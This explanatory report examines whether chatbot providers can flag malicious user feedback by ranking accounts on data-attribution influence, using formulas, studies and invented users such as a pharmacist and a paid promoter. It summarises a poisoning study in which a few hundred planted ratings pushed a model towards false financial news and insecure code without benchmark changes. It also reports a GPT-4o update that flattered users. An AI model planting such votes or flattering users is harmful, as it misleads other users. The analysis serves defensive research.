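# High influence and malicious intent in flagging user feedback

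## How user feedback trains a model, and how influential accounts get flagged

Many companies that run AI chatbots ask users to rate the answers. A user can click a thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick the better of two answers, and the company can later train the model on these votes. Unlike ratings from hired annotators, this feedback comes from the people who use the product. It also lets every account slightly influence how the model behaves for everyone else.

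Some users may abuse their say in how a model is trained. Manipulation here means giving feedback that looks like an ordinary rating but is meant to change what the model does for others. When it works through the model's training data, it is called poisoning. A thumbs up doesn't record the user's motive, but a provider can try to measure its effect with data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training item changed a model's behaviour. The provider could then easily rank accounts by how much they changed the model and treat the top ones as suspects. But people with rare knowledge or unusual needs may also change the model a lot, in good faith. It therefore matters whether high influence is any evidence of bad intent, and what happens to honest users when a provider assumes it is.

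### From a rating to a changed model

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of a text and drawing from them. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. When a user votes on the model's answer to a prompt, the provider stores the prompt, answer and vote together as one training item. The provider pools this item with those from other users and later adjusts the parameters by training on the pool.

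A common way to train on user feedback is to use a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. When users choose between two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice, which here is 0.31 if the user picked A and 1.31 if the user picked B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower this loss.

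Once the reward model is ready, the provider uses it to train the main model. The main model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most of these prompts never had a human vote, so the reward model generalizes from the votes it was trained on. One person's vote can therefore change the answers other users read.

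*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used heart emojis to train a model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot attach hearts to about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get one. The main model then produced four answers per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. The researchers also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. Optimizing too hard for hearts also taught the model to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

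That set-up gives extra influence to the few users who react, because their feedback stands in for that of the many who don't. The team also raised the share of messages with hearts from 0.1% in the raw traffic to 10% in the training data, which gave each heart more than a hundred times its original weight relative to a message without one.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar loop in ChatGPT, and a case where it went wrong. In an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI attributed the failure to several changes acting together, and thought the user votes had probably amplified it, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its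 account, this effect came from large numbers of ordinary votes, with no manipulator involved.

A provider can also skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the votes. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a pair of answers and widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), works from single thumbs up or down and needs no pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO multiplies each adjustment by a factor that shrinks towards zero as this gap grows, so a vote that the model already predicts well changes it little.

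By either route, votes normally enter training without names attached. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach as pooling everyone's feedback anonymously, and so sidestepping the question of how to combine feedback from people who disagree. To learn how one account affected the model, a provider has to keep a log that links each item of feedback to an account, then work out the effect afterward.

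### Measuring what one rating changed

The cleanest definition of influence is leave-one-out, which compares a model trained on all the feedback with one trained on all but one item. The item's influence on a quantity is that quantity's value in the first model minus its value in the second.

Suppose the model trained on all the data advises cooks to rinse rice with probability 0.62, and the model trained without one particular thumbs up does so with probability 0.60. The influence of that thumbs up on the probability of this advice is +0.02. Its influence might be −0.02 on the probability of the opposite advice and zero on answers about tax law. A claim that a rating has high influence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity the rating affects and in which direction.

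Nobody can retrain a large model once for every rating. Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s and which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model:

$$f(\theta_{\text{with}}) - f(\theta_{\text{without}}) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

The left side is the leave-one-out definition and the right side is the estimate. The symbols are these:

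- z is the training item in question, for instance one vote with its prompt and answer, and n is the number of items in the training set.
- θ stands for the model's parameters. θ_with and θ_without are their values after training with and without z, and θ* is the set of values that the provider actually has, from training on everything.
- f is the quantity of interest, such as the chance of one answer.
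- ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on item z, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ predicts that vote.
- ∇_θ is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which the quantity after it changes as that parameter changes.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction around θ*. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
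- ⊤ lays the first list on its side, so that the whole product comes out as one number.

The right side is easiest to read from the end. The last term gives the direction in which moving the parameters raises the loss on z fastest, and the minus sign reverses it because training lowers the loss. The inverse Hessian then rescales the move, so that an item shifts the parameters less where the rest of the feedback constrains them more tightly. The first gradient converts the shift in parameters into a change in f. The factor 1/n appears because each item has weight 1/n in the average loss.

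*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to reward models. It defines f as the loss on a small set of trusted examples, so a positive score marks a harmful vote. It leaves out the factor 1/n, which is the same for every item and does not affect the order. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign, so a positive score marks an item that lowers the loss. An engineer who mixed up the two conventions would rank the items in reverse order.

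The estimate has known weaknesses. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do. The standard repairs make the formula computable but shift it away from the leave-one-out effect it should estimate. That effect is itself unsteady, because two training runs on the same data differ by chance. The team checked the method on small language models by withholding known material and retraining. The items with the highest scores were on average relevant to the behaviour in question, but many did not contain the property under test. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) adds that even a successful retraining check on a small model does not mean that the scores predict the size of the effect. A provider who uses such scores has a rough and quite noisy ordering of ratings by effect.

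The computation required used to be a further obstacle. For a model with seven billion parameters, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practitioners replace it with something simpler or leave it out. Even without it, Zhang and colleagues needed about ten hours on one high-end processor to score 5,000 preference pairs for a model with one billion parameters. Min and colleagues reduced the resources needed by compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They processed 100,000 items in 11.1 hours, then computed the scores in about a minute and a half. At that rate, a million ratings, the size of the Meta training set, would take under five days, so a large provider could score every vote.

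### From ratings to accounts

The quantity f can be the model's prediction for any item, including the one whose influence is being measured. Sindlinger and colleagues write the score for a training item z and a query z′ as the product of their two gradients with the inverse Hessian between them. If z′ is a different item, the score is called cross-influence and measures how much the vote z changed the model's prediction for z′. If z′ is z itself, the score is called self-influence, or memorization, and measures how much training on the vote improved the model's prediction of it. Under the formula's assumptions, self-influence is never negative, because training on an item can only help the model predict that item, but cross-influence can have either sign.

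Feedback can have high self-influence but little cross-influence. For example, a user might rate one answer about the spelling of a family name that no other user ever mentions. The model would have predicted this rating badly without training on it, so its self-influence is high, but its effect on other users' answers may be close to zero. Manipulation aims to change what other people see, so cross-influence is the relevant measure. Self-influence still has a practical advantage, because a provider can compute it without first deciding which prompts to worry about.

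Account influence is the combined influence of all the feedback from one account. Strictly, a provider would measure it by leaving out the whole account and retraining. The simple estimate adds up the item scores:

$$\text{account influence on } f \;\approx\; \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{account}} \text{influence of } z \text{ on } f$$

A provider can reasonably score accounts in several ways, each of which yields a different list of "most influential" accounts. An account with three votes whose influences on some answer are +0.02, +0.01 and −0.03 has a total of zero. If the provider ignores signs and adds the sizes, the total is 0.06, and the account may rank much higher. Adding also favours people who vote often, so a provider might divide by the number of votes, but that raises accounts with a single highly influential vote. Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length so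 that a few very large ones do not dominate the scores, and a provider could do the same.

Summing the effects of individual votes can also understate an account's influence when the votes are redundant. Suppose an account casts ten nearly identical votes. Removing any one of them changes little because the other nine are enough to produce the same answer from the model, so every leave-one-out effect is small, and so is their total. Yet removing all ten changes the answer. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* lists this kind of redundancy among the effects that influence functions may fail to capture, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite work that finds the same defect in leave-one-out itself. A provider can avoid the problem for a single account by retraining without it, but cannot do this for millions of accounts.

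The flagging rule ranks accounts by influence and treats the top ones as suspects. A provider would pick one or more quantities to watch, score every vote by its influence on them, total the scores by account, and flag the accounts above a cutoff, such as the top 1%. A flag triggers review of the account, discounting of its votes or exclusion from training. Choosing the quantity is difficult because the provider usually won't know which answer a manipulator wants. If it did, it could watch the probability of that answer. Otherwise it has to use something more general, such as the average size of the change over a broad set of prompts, or self-influence. A provider could well adopt this rule, but OpenAI's description of its training doesn't mention ranking accounts, and this report doesn't assume that any provider does so.

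### Why a provider would want such a rule

Wojtowicz and colleagues note that people who can influence a model's behavior may misreport their preferences to benefit themselves, which leaves others worse off. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. They did no major filtering of it before training their reward model and relied on a separate safety reward to limit the effects.

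*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; the machine-learning conference ICLR lists a 2026 version) tested how far one person could get using only prompts and votes. On one model with seven billion parameters, and with simulated feedback, 200 planted ratings in a training set of 2,000 led the model to choose false financial news in about 81% of tests. Adding thousands of ordinary ratings weakened the effect only slightly. In one configuration with 10,000 ordinary examples, the rate was still 73%, against 34% for the model before any planting. The effect depended mainly on the number of planted ratings and much less on their share of the total, so a provider cannot rely on a large volume of honest feedback for protection.

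Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider who checks a new model only against standard benchmarks would see nothing wrong. This is a strong reason to examine the feedback itself.

The result is limited because the tests mostly made the model choose between a true statement and a planted one. When asked open questions, the model mostly kept to what it had learned before. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were planted, the false claim appeared in only 16% of free answers. Insecure programming habits carried over more readily, appearing in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions after training with 200 planted examples out of 2,000. Under DPO, the team reports 11% for forced choices and 5% for open answers. It calls these figures comparable to the main results, but they look much weaker. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may also have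 safeguards that the open models in the experiment lack.

Still, a provider does not need to believe the highest figures to be worried. If a few hundred ratings from one person can shift a model at all, and honest ratings do not cancel the effect, the provider has good reason to find out which accounts are responsible. Data attribution is a way to identify them.

### The inference behind the flag

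Finding the accounts that changed the model is one thing, and treating them as suspects takes an argument. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Poisoning that works must have high influence.
2. This account has high influence.
3. So this account is poisoning the model.

The first premise, that successful poisoning has high influence, is nearly true by definition, because poisoning that doesn't change the model has failed. However, the influence may be spread across a group of accounts, none of them remarkable alone, and the top of the list then misses them. The second premise, that the flagged account has high influence, is a measurement with the weaknesses described above. Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that the account is malicious. A forged cheque has to be for a decent sum to be worth the forger's trouble, but no bank would conclude that a cheque is forged because it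 is for a decent sum. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. "All P are Q" and "this is Q" do not imply "this is P", because things other than P may also be Q.

The first premise supports two weaker conclusions, neither of which shows that an influential account is guilty. An account with no influence on some quantity has not poisoned it on its own, so a reliable influence score could help to clear people. A high score might also somewhat raise the odds that an account is manipulating, by an amount that depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are manipulating.

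An experiment by Min and colleagues gives an idea of what appears at the top of such a list. To find bad labels, they ranked a public set of human preference labels, which nobody had tampered with, by how much each harmed a reward model's performance on examples where the better answer was also the shorter. When people checked the hundred most harmful labels, they found 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random hundred, 13 were wrong. The ranking found errors at more than three times the random rate, but more than a third of the labels it ranked as most harmful were correct. The wrong ones were, as far as anyone knows, honest mistakes by annotators who preferred long answers. Min and colleagues did not claim to be looking for malicious annotators.

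Three invented accounts, all near the top of a provider's ranking, make the difficulty concrete.

The dialect speaker writes to the chatbot in a minority dialect that few other users write in. The model tends to answer in the standard language and sometimes "corrects" her grammar. For months, she has voted these answers down and voted up the ones where the model replies in her dialect or at least accepts it without comment. Her votes have a large positive influence on the chance that the model answers in the dialect when someone writes in it.

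The pharmacist seldom votes. He noticed that the model gives the wrong dosing interval for a rarely prescribed drug, a mistake that could hurt a patient. He asked the question in several ways, downvoted each wrong answer, and chose the correct interval whenever the model showed him two answers side by side. Because hardly anyone else has rated answers about this drug, his few votes have a large negative influence on the chance that the model gives the wrong interval.

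A mattress firm pays the promoter to ask for advice on back pain and poor sleep, vote up every answer that names its brand, and vote down those that name a competitor. He poses as an ordinary customer. The firm is paying for his votes' large positive influence on the chance that the model recommends the brand to other people.

Only the promoter is manipulating the model. The dialect speaker and the pharmacist also want it to change, and the pharmacist certainly hopes it will change for others, but their votes are sincere ratings of the answers. A ranking by size of effect lists only account numbers and scores, and all three accounts have large scores, so the rule flags them all.

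## Why rare but legitimate feedback has high influence

The dialect speaker and the pharmacist score high largely because few other people vote on prompts like theirs. Suppose a model sorts prompts into kinds and, for each kind, estimates how likely users are to approve of a certain answer by averaging the votes so far, with a thumbs up as 1 and a thumbs down as 0. If the n earlier votes average a, a new vote v changes the estimate from a to (na + v)/(n + 1), which is a move of

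$$\frac{v-a}{n+1}.$$

When a rare kind of prompt has 4 earlier votes, a new vote moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards that vote. For a common kind with 9,999 earlier votes, the estimate moves a ten-thousandth of the way. If both estimates start at 0.5 and each gets a thumbs up, the first rises to 0.6 and the second to 0.50005. The difference comes from the number of earlier votes, since the formula doesn't include the users' motives.

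Averaged over all traffic, though, the rare vote and the common vote have about the same influence. Suppose the provider has a million votes, and future prompts arrive in the same proportions. Out of every million prompts, 5 are then of the rare kind and 10,000 of the common kind. The rare vote raises the estimate by 0.1 on 5 prompts, and the common vote raises it by 0.00005 on 10,000 prompts, so each adds a total of 0.5.

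The rare user stands out when the provider measures influence more narrowly. The rare vote's self-influence, its effect on the model's prediction for that same vote, is 0.1, which is 2,000 times the 0.00005 of a common vote. The ratio is the same for influence on other prompts of the user's own kind. It is also the same if the provider squares each change before averaging over traffic, which is often done to stop rises and falls from cancelling out. The ratio stays this high because squaring gives a large change on a few prompts more weight than a small change on many.

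A provider looking for poisoning has good reason to use one of these narrower measures, because a manipulator may care about only a few topics and an average over all traffic would hide his effect. But a measure sensitive enough to detect the promoter's effect on answers about mattresses will also detect the pharmacist's effect on answers about the drug.

### Leverage and residual

A real model doesn't keep a separate average for each kind of prompt. All its predictions depend on the same parameters, so a vote about one drug can also move its predictions about another. Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an input's features, is the simplest model of this type. The influence of a data point on its own prediction then has an exact formula:

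$$\hat y_i^{\text{with}} - \hat y_i^{\text{without}} \;=\; h_i\,\bigl(y_i - \hat y_i^{\text{without}}\bigr), \qquad h_i = x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$$

Here y_i is the observed value, the two ŷ_i are the predictions of models fitted with and without point i, x_i lists the point's features, and X is the table of features for all the points. The number h_i is the point's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1, depends only on the inputs, and is high when few other points resemble this one. The bracket holds the residual, the amount by which the model misses the value when it hasn't seen it. (Textbooks often compute the residual from the model fitted with the point, which gives a smaller number.)

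Vote averaging is a special case, with leverage 1/(n + 1) and residual v − a. In linear regression, the points' leverages add up to the number of parameters. The averaging model has one parameter for each kind of prompt, so the voters on each kind share a total leverage of 1. Five people share that total for the rare kind of prompt, while ten thousand share it for the common kind.

The influence formula for reward models has the same two ingredients as the one for linear regression, a residual and leverage. The residual is one minus the probability that the model gave to the user's choice, and the gradient of the loss on a vote is proportional to it. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1, the model gave A a 73% chance of being preferred, so the residual is 0.27 for a user who picks A and 0.73 for one who picks B. Self-influence contains the vote's gradient twice, so the residual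 is squared and a vote for B scores about seven times as high as a vote for A. The inverse Hessian acts as the leverage, because it gives a vote more effect where few others constrain the parameters.

A vote has high influence only if it has both a large residual and high leverage. A contrarian's downvote on a popular pancake recipe has a large residual but hardly any leverage. A dialect speaker's votes have leverage, but if the model already predicts them well, the residual is almost zero. Large residuals and high leverage still tend to occur together. Training lowers the average loss, and a kind of prompt with five votes in a million barely affects that average, so the model learns the majority's pattern and applies it to the rare prompts, where it is more often wrong. Mattress questions are common, so the promoter has to vote far more often than the pharmacist to have the same effect on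 the answers he cares about.

### Why a model needs its rare examples

None of this shows that rare votes should influence a model so much. However, Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data has a long tail of rare cases, a model has to memorize some single examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. Machine-learning courses have generally taught that memorization is the opposite of generalization, the ability to handle new cases. Feldman's argument concerns classifiers, which assign one of several labels to an input.

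It starts from the idea that each class of data is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each one is, and it often can't label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen at least one example. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once, so the model has only one example to learn each of them from.

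Feldman measures memorization as an example's self-influence, which is how much training on the example raises the chance that the model gives it the recorded label. A value near 1 means that the model gives that label only because it trained on the example.

The benefit of memorizing a single example depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about 1 in n future cases, memorizing its only example improves accuracy by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, the benefit is almost zero. Feldman calls the first kind of example atypical and the second an outlier. The theory's main point is that a learner that has seen one example of each can't tell them apart.

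In one of the paper's set-ups, half of all cases come from 500 kinds that each have a frequency of one in a thousand, and half come from 500,000 kinds that each have a frequency of one in a million. A training set of n = 1,000 cases will contain about 184 kinds from the first group that appear exactly once, and about 500 from the second. Only the 184 are worth remembering, but all 684 look the same in the data, so a learner can't remember the 184 without remembering the other 500 too.

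Skipping such examples has a price:

$$\text{excess error} \;\ge\; \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples the model gets wrong}), \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

The excess is measured against the best possible learner, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E averages over the frequencies that subpopulations can have. The fraction τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen exactly once. Feldman computes it for 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In this case τ₁ is about 0.47/n and the rarest subpopulation has a frequency of about 0.09/n, so a subpopulation seen once is, on average, about five times as common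 as the rarest. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%.

Fitting rare examples can be the best policy even when some labels are wrong. In a crowded subpopulation, the neighbouring examples outweigh a wrong label. The only example of its kind has no neighbours to check it against, so it is best to fit its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. A good learner will therefore memorize some errors along with the useful rare cases. Similarly, a learner cannot distinguish a planted vote about a rare drug from a pharmacist's correction without information from outside that vote.

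The theory also needs a link between self-influence and influence on other people's prompts, because memorizing one example helps only if the model then treats the rest of the subpopulation the same way. Feldman explicitly assumes this link, calls it coupling, and shows that it holds for some simple classifiers and is plausible for neural networks. With coupling, memorizing one dialect speaker's vote also changes the model's answers to others who write as she does. The theory doesn't fit user feedback perfectly, because it gives each subpopulation one correct label, and people who share a dialect may well want different answers.

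### Testing the theory on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for these effects in trained networks. Measuring leave-one-out influence directly for 50,000 examples would have taken millions of training runs. Instead, they trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each model a random 70% of the training images. Each image was therefore in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600. The difference in accuracy between these two sets of models estimates the image's influence, and the same 2,000 models can be used for every image.

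About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the model's chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the memorized images included mislabelled photographs and unhelpful outliers, whose removal should not lower accuracy, so the useful ones probably matter more than the average memorized image. A provider who treated this level of self-influence as suspicious would have flagged about a third of a standard dataset.

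The more specific prediction was that single training images should matter a great deal for a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike to people. The pairs with the largest effects were usually near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which reflect how people assembled the dataset more than they reflect rare subpopulations. But more than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects than these.

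In a second experiment, on a smaller set of images called CIFAR-100, the effect was narrow. Removing the training images that belonged to such pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the test images that depended on them fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. The vote-averaging example suggests the same pattern, with a small effect on traffic as a whole and a very large one on a few kinds of input. The same search found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each digit.

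### From images to language

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the test on text, using DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and three classification tasks. They measured memorization by each training example's self-influence, which they computed with influence functions like those a provider might apply to votes. For film reviews, annotators had already marked individual phrases as positive or negative, so the researchers could also check whether the memorized examples were unusual. Positive phrases made up 23% of the phrases in all negative reviews, 36% in the tenth with the highest self-influence, and 15% in the tenth with the lowest. The most memorized reviews mostly praised a film before condemning it, or the reverse. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

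*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) compared a simple linear model, which can't memorize rare examples, with a network of 66 million parameters, which can. If the large network's advantage comes partly from rare examples, removing the most memorized examples should reduce it. Removing them did reduce the advantage, but only slightly.

A rare example may also be useful beyond its own subpopulation. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied inputs that combine several features, some of which appear only once in the training data. They proved that a linear model that memorizes its training set can usually handle combinations of these rare features that no training example contained. They also tested the idea on small neural networks. Each input was three images that stood for digits, and the network had to give their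 sum. Ten of the images were handwritten characters that appeared exactly once in training, and the test inputs combined two of them.

Networks that read each image separately before adding did well when they had memorized the training data, with a test loss between 0.14 and 0.18. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters used here to discourage memorization, raised the training loss only a little but raised the test loss to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer failed with or without weight decay, with a loss of about 23, so the benefit of memorization depends on the model's design.

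If something similar holds for chatbots, a rare vote could improve answers to questions that nobody has rated. Suppose the pharmacist corrects the dosing interval of a rare drug, and a nurse elsewhere corrects the advice for a rare kidney condition. The model might then answer better when someone with that condition asks about that drug. Zhou and colleagues don't claim this much. Their theory covers linear models and their networks are small, and they point out that composition can do harm when rare examples are mislabelled. A planted vote could presumably harm answers to unrated questions in the same way.

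Research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements, also examines the role of examples seen only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For an idealized learner, it proves a lower bound on errors that depends on the share of prompts appearing exactly once in the training data. The bound builds on a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of a sample that appeared exactly once to estimate the probability that the next draw will be new. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examines the relation empirically and describes hallucination as governed mainly by the share of facts seen once and by miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

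Neither work measures the influence of a user's vote. But both suggest that a model makes more mistakes where it has little data, and a vote that corrects such a mistake has a large residual.

### Dialect speakers, specialists and people with rare needs

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about dialect speakers. It tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers with software that applies known rules of the dialect. Every model picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. For a prompt about how to "kill the lights" in a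 room, one model scored the helpful answer higher in mainstream English but scored a refusal higher when the answers were in dialect.

Given a prompt in African American Language, all 17 reward models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher, on average, than the dialect version. A user who prefers answers in this dialect will therefore often vote against the model's prediction, and her votes will have large residuals.

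Leverage is probably also high. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over the public datasets used to train many of these models. The classifier scored text from 0 to 1 for resemblance to African American Language. Each model's training data averaged between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for text people wrote in the dialect. They suggest that this scarcity partly explains the lower accuracy.

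The study's translation software can make mistakes, and its accuracy test assumes that translation doesn't change people's preferences. In a separate test on human-written text, slightly more models favoured the dialect than mainstream English, and many showed no strong preference. The residuals may not differ much between the two groups. The models were wrong on about 22% of the original prompts and 26% of the translated ones, an increase of less than a fifth, whereas leverage can differ by a factor of thousands. If dialect speakers do reach the top of an influence ranking, it is probably mostly because so few of them are in the data.

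Speakers of the same dialect don't all want the same thing, either. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English. So when one speaker votes for answers in dialect, the provider learns something it couldn't infer from how she writes. But another speaker may not welcome her votes if they change the answers he gets.

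The evidence for specialists is less direct. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that language models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. It singles out healthcare and law as worrying cases because rare technical terms are common there and users often lack the expertise to notice a mistake. The pharmacist's drug is one of these rare concepts, and few of the people who ask about it could correct the model. If the reward model gives the wrong interval a 90% chance of being preferred, his choice of the right one has a residual of 0.9, and he may be the only person voting on that kind of prompt.

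The same scores can be useful for learning from experts. Min and colleagues used influence functions to guide non-expert labellers towards experts' judgements in one experiment, where a high score marked something worth learning from or correcting.

Unusual preferences give a user high influence only when something in the prompt sets her apart. Imagine a blind user whose screen reader handles tables badly, and who downvotes every answer that contains one. If she mentions the screen reader in her prompts, the model can learn to answer those prompts in plain text. Few other users write such prompts, so her votes have high leverage. If she asks ordinary questions without mentioning it, her votes are mixed with thousands from people who like tables. Each of her votes then has a large residual but little leverage, and the model mostly learns to keep using tables. Her feedback is likely to have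 little effect, and her votes will also rank low by influence.

### Do pretrained models need rare votes less?

Developers train a large language model on an enormous amount of text, including text in minority dialects and about rare drugs, before they train it on any user feedback. A single vote might therefore affect the model much less than a single photograph affects an image classifier trained from scratch.

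The averaging example can account for pretraining by treating it as m imaginary earlier votes on every kind of prompt. A new vote then moves the estimate by (v − a)/(n + m + 1), where a now includes the imaginary votes. With m = 1,000 and equal gaps, the vote on the rare kind moves its estimate about 11 times as far as the vote on the common kind, down from 2,000 times. Pretraining can also close the gap. If the model already gives the right dosing interval and the reward model already prefers it, the pharmacist's vote changes almost nothing.

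Some experiments support the objection. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pre-trained language models came close to the best results even when trained on data with extremely noisy labels. When Feldman and Zhang trained only the last layer of an image network and kept the rest fixed, the number of CIFAR-100 images with a memorization score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. However, they had first trained the fixed layers on the same images, and they explained that the network had probably already memorized the rare ones. A language model not previously trained on the pharmacist's correction would not have this advantage.

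Other results count against it. Tänzer and colleagues also found that pretrained models learn mainly from frequent patterns and largely fail to recognize rare names or learn from a few examples. This suggests that a model may sometimes ignore a rare vote altogether, which may be a different problem for the pharmacist. Zheng and Jiang found the long-tail pattern in a pretrained model, DistilBERT, even though they froze the first four of its six layers. DistilBERT is tiny by present standards, but greater size doesn't obviously remove the effect. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) cites work showing that memorization increases with model size, although this work concerns reproducing training text, not learning from a single label.

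The dialect results are perhaps more relevant because they concern reward models. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, all built on pretrained language models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters, and every one was less accurate on the translated text. Pretraining may teach a model to read a dialect without teaching it what a speaker wants in reply. It can help more with matters of fact, but only where the pretraining text was accurate and plentiful enough.

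Pretraining probably reduces the influence of most rare votes, and may reduce it to almost nothing where the model already predicts them well. It has less effect where the model is wrong or has little relevant information, which is where rare users have the most reason to vote. A general fall in influence also makes little difference to a provider who flags accounts by rank, because if every score shrank by the same factor, the top 1% would contain the same people.

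## What makes feedback malicious, and why influence does not show it

An account's influence depends on how few other people vote on similar prompts and how badly the model predicted the votes. Malice depends on why the person voted. Feedback is malicious when all of the following are true:

- The person votes in order to change what the model does for other people.
- The person conceals that aim from the provider.
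- The vote is insincere, meaning that it doesn't report what the person thinks of the answer.

The promoter meets all three conditions. He votes to get the mattress recommended to strangers, poses as a customer, and would vote the same way even if the answer were useless. The payment alone doesn't make his votes malicious, since companies also pay annotators to rate answers.

Research on manipulation uses similar elements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) calls an influence manipulative if someone intends to steer a specific target towards an outcome, and either intends some aspect of the influence to stay hidden or disregards that it does. Both works concern influence on people, whereas user feedback acts directly on a model and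 through it affects other users, who usually don't know that anyone voted.

The definition used here leaves out harm, because planted votes may turn out to be harmless and sincere votes may do damage. It also leaves out incentives, which are only evidence of an aim. It has to include sincerity because many users hope their votes will improve the model for others. They aren't concealing that hope, since a thumbs-up button gives them no way to express it. The promoter does conceal his aim, because he takes steps to stop the provider from learning it, such as inventing a bad back.

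### Hard cases

An honest minority view, such as the dialect speaker's, is fairly easy to classify, because the votes are sincere. The same is true of a vegan who votes down every recipe with butter. Her votes are sincere even if she stages her prompts, asking for such recipes only to vote them down. If staged prompts counted as insincere, so would the pharmacist's question about a dosing interval he already knew.

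An honest mistake is not malicious, although it may be hard to recognize as honest afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. A provider that asks a user to explain an old vote may therefore hear a sincere defence of a vote the user never meant to cast. Mistakes can also add up. In reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters, Wu found that the reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupt, while accuracy on the standard test hardly changed.

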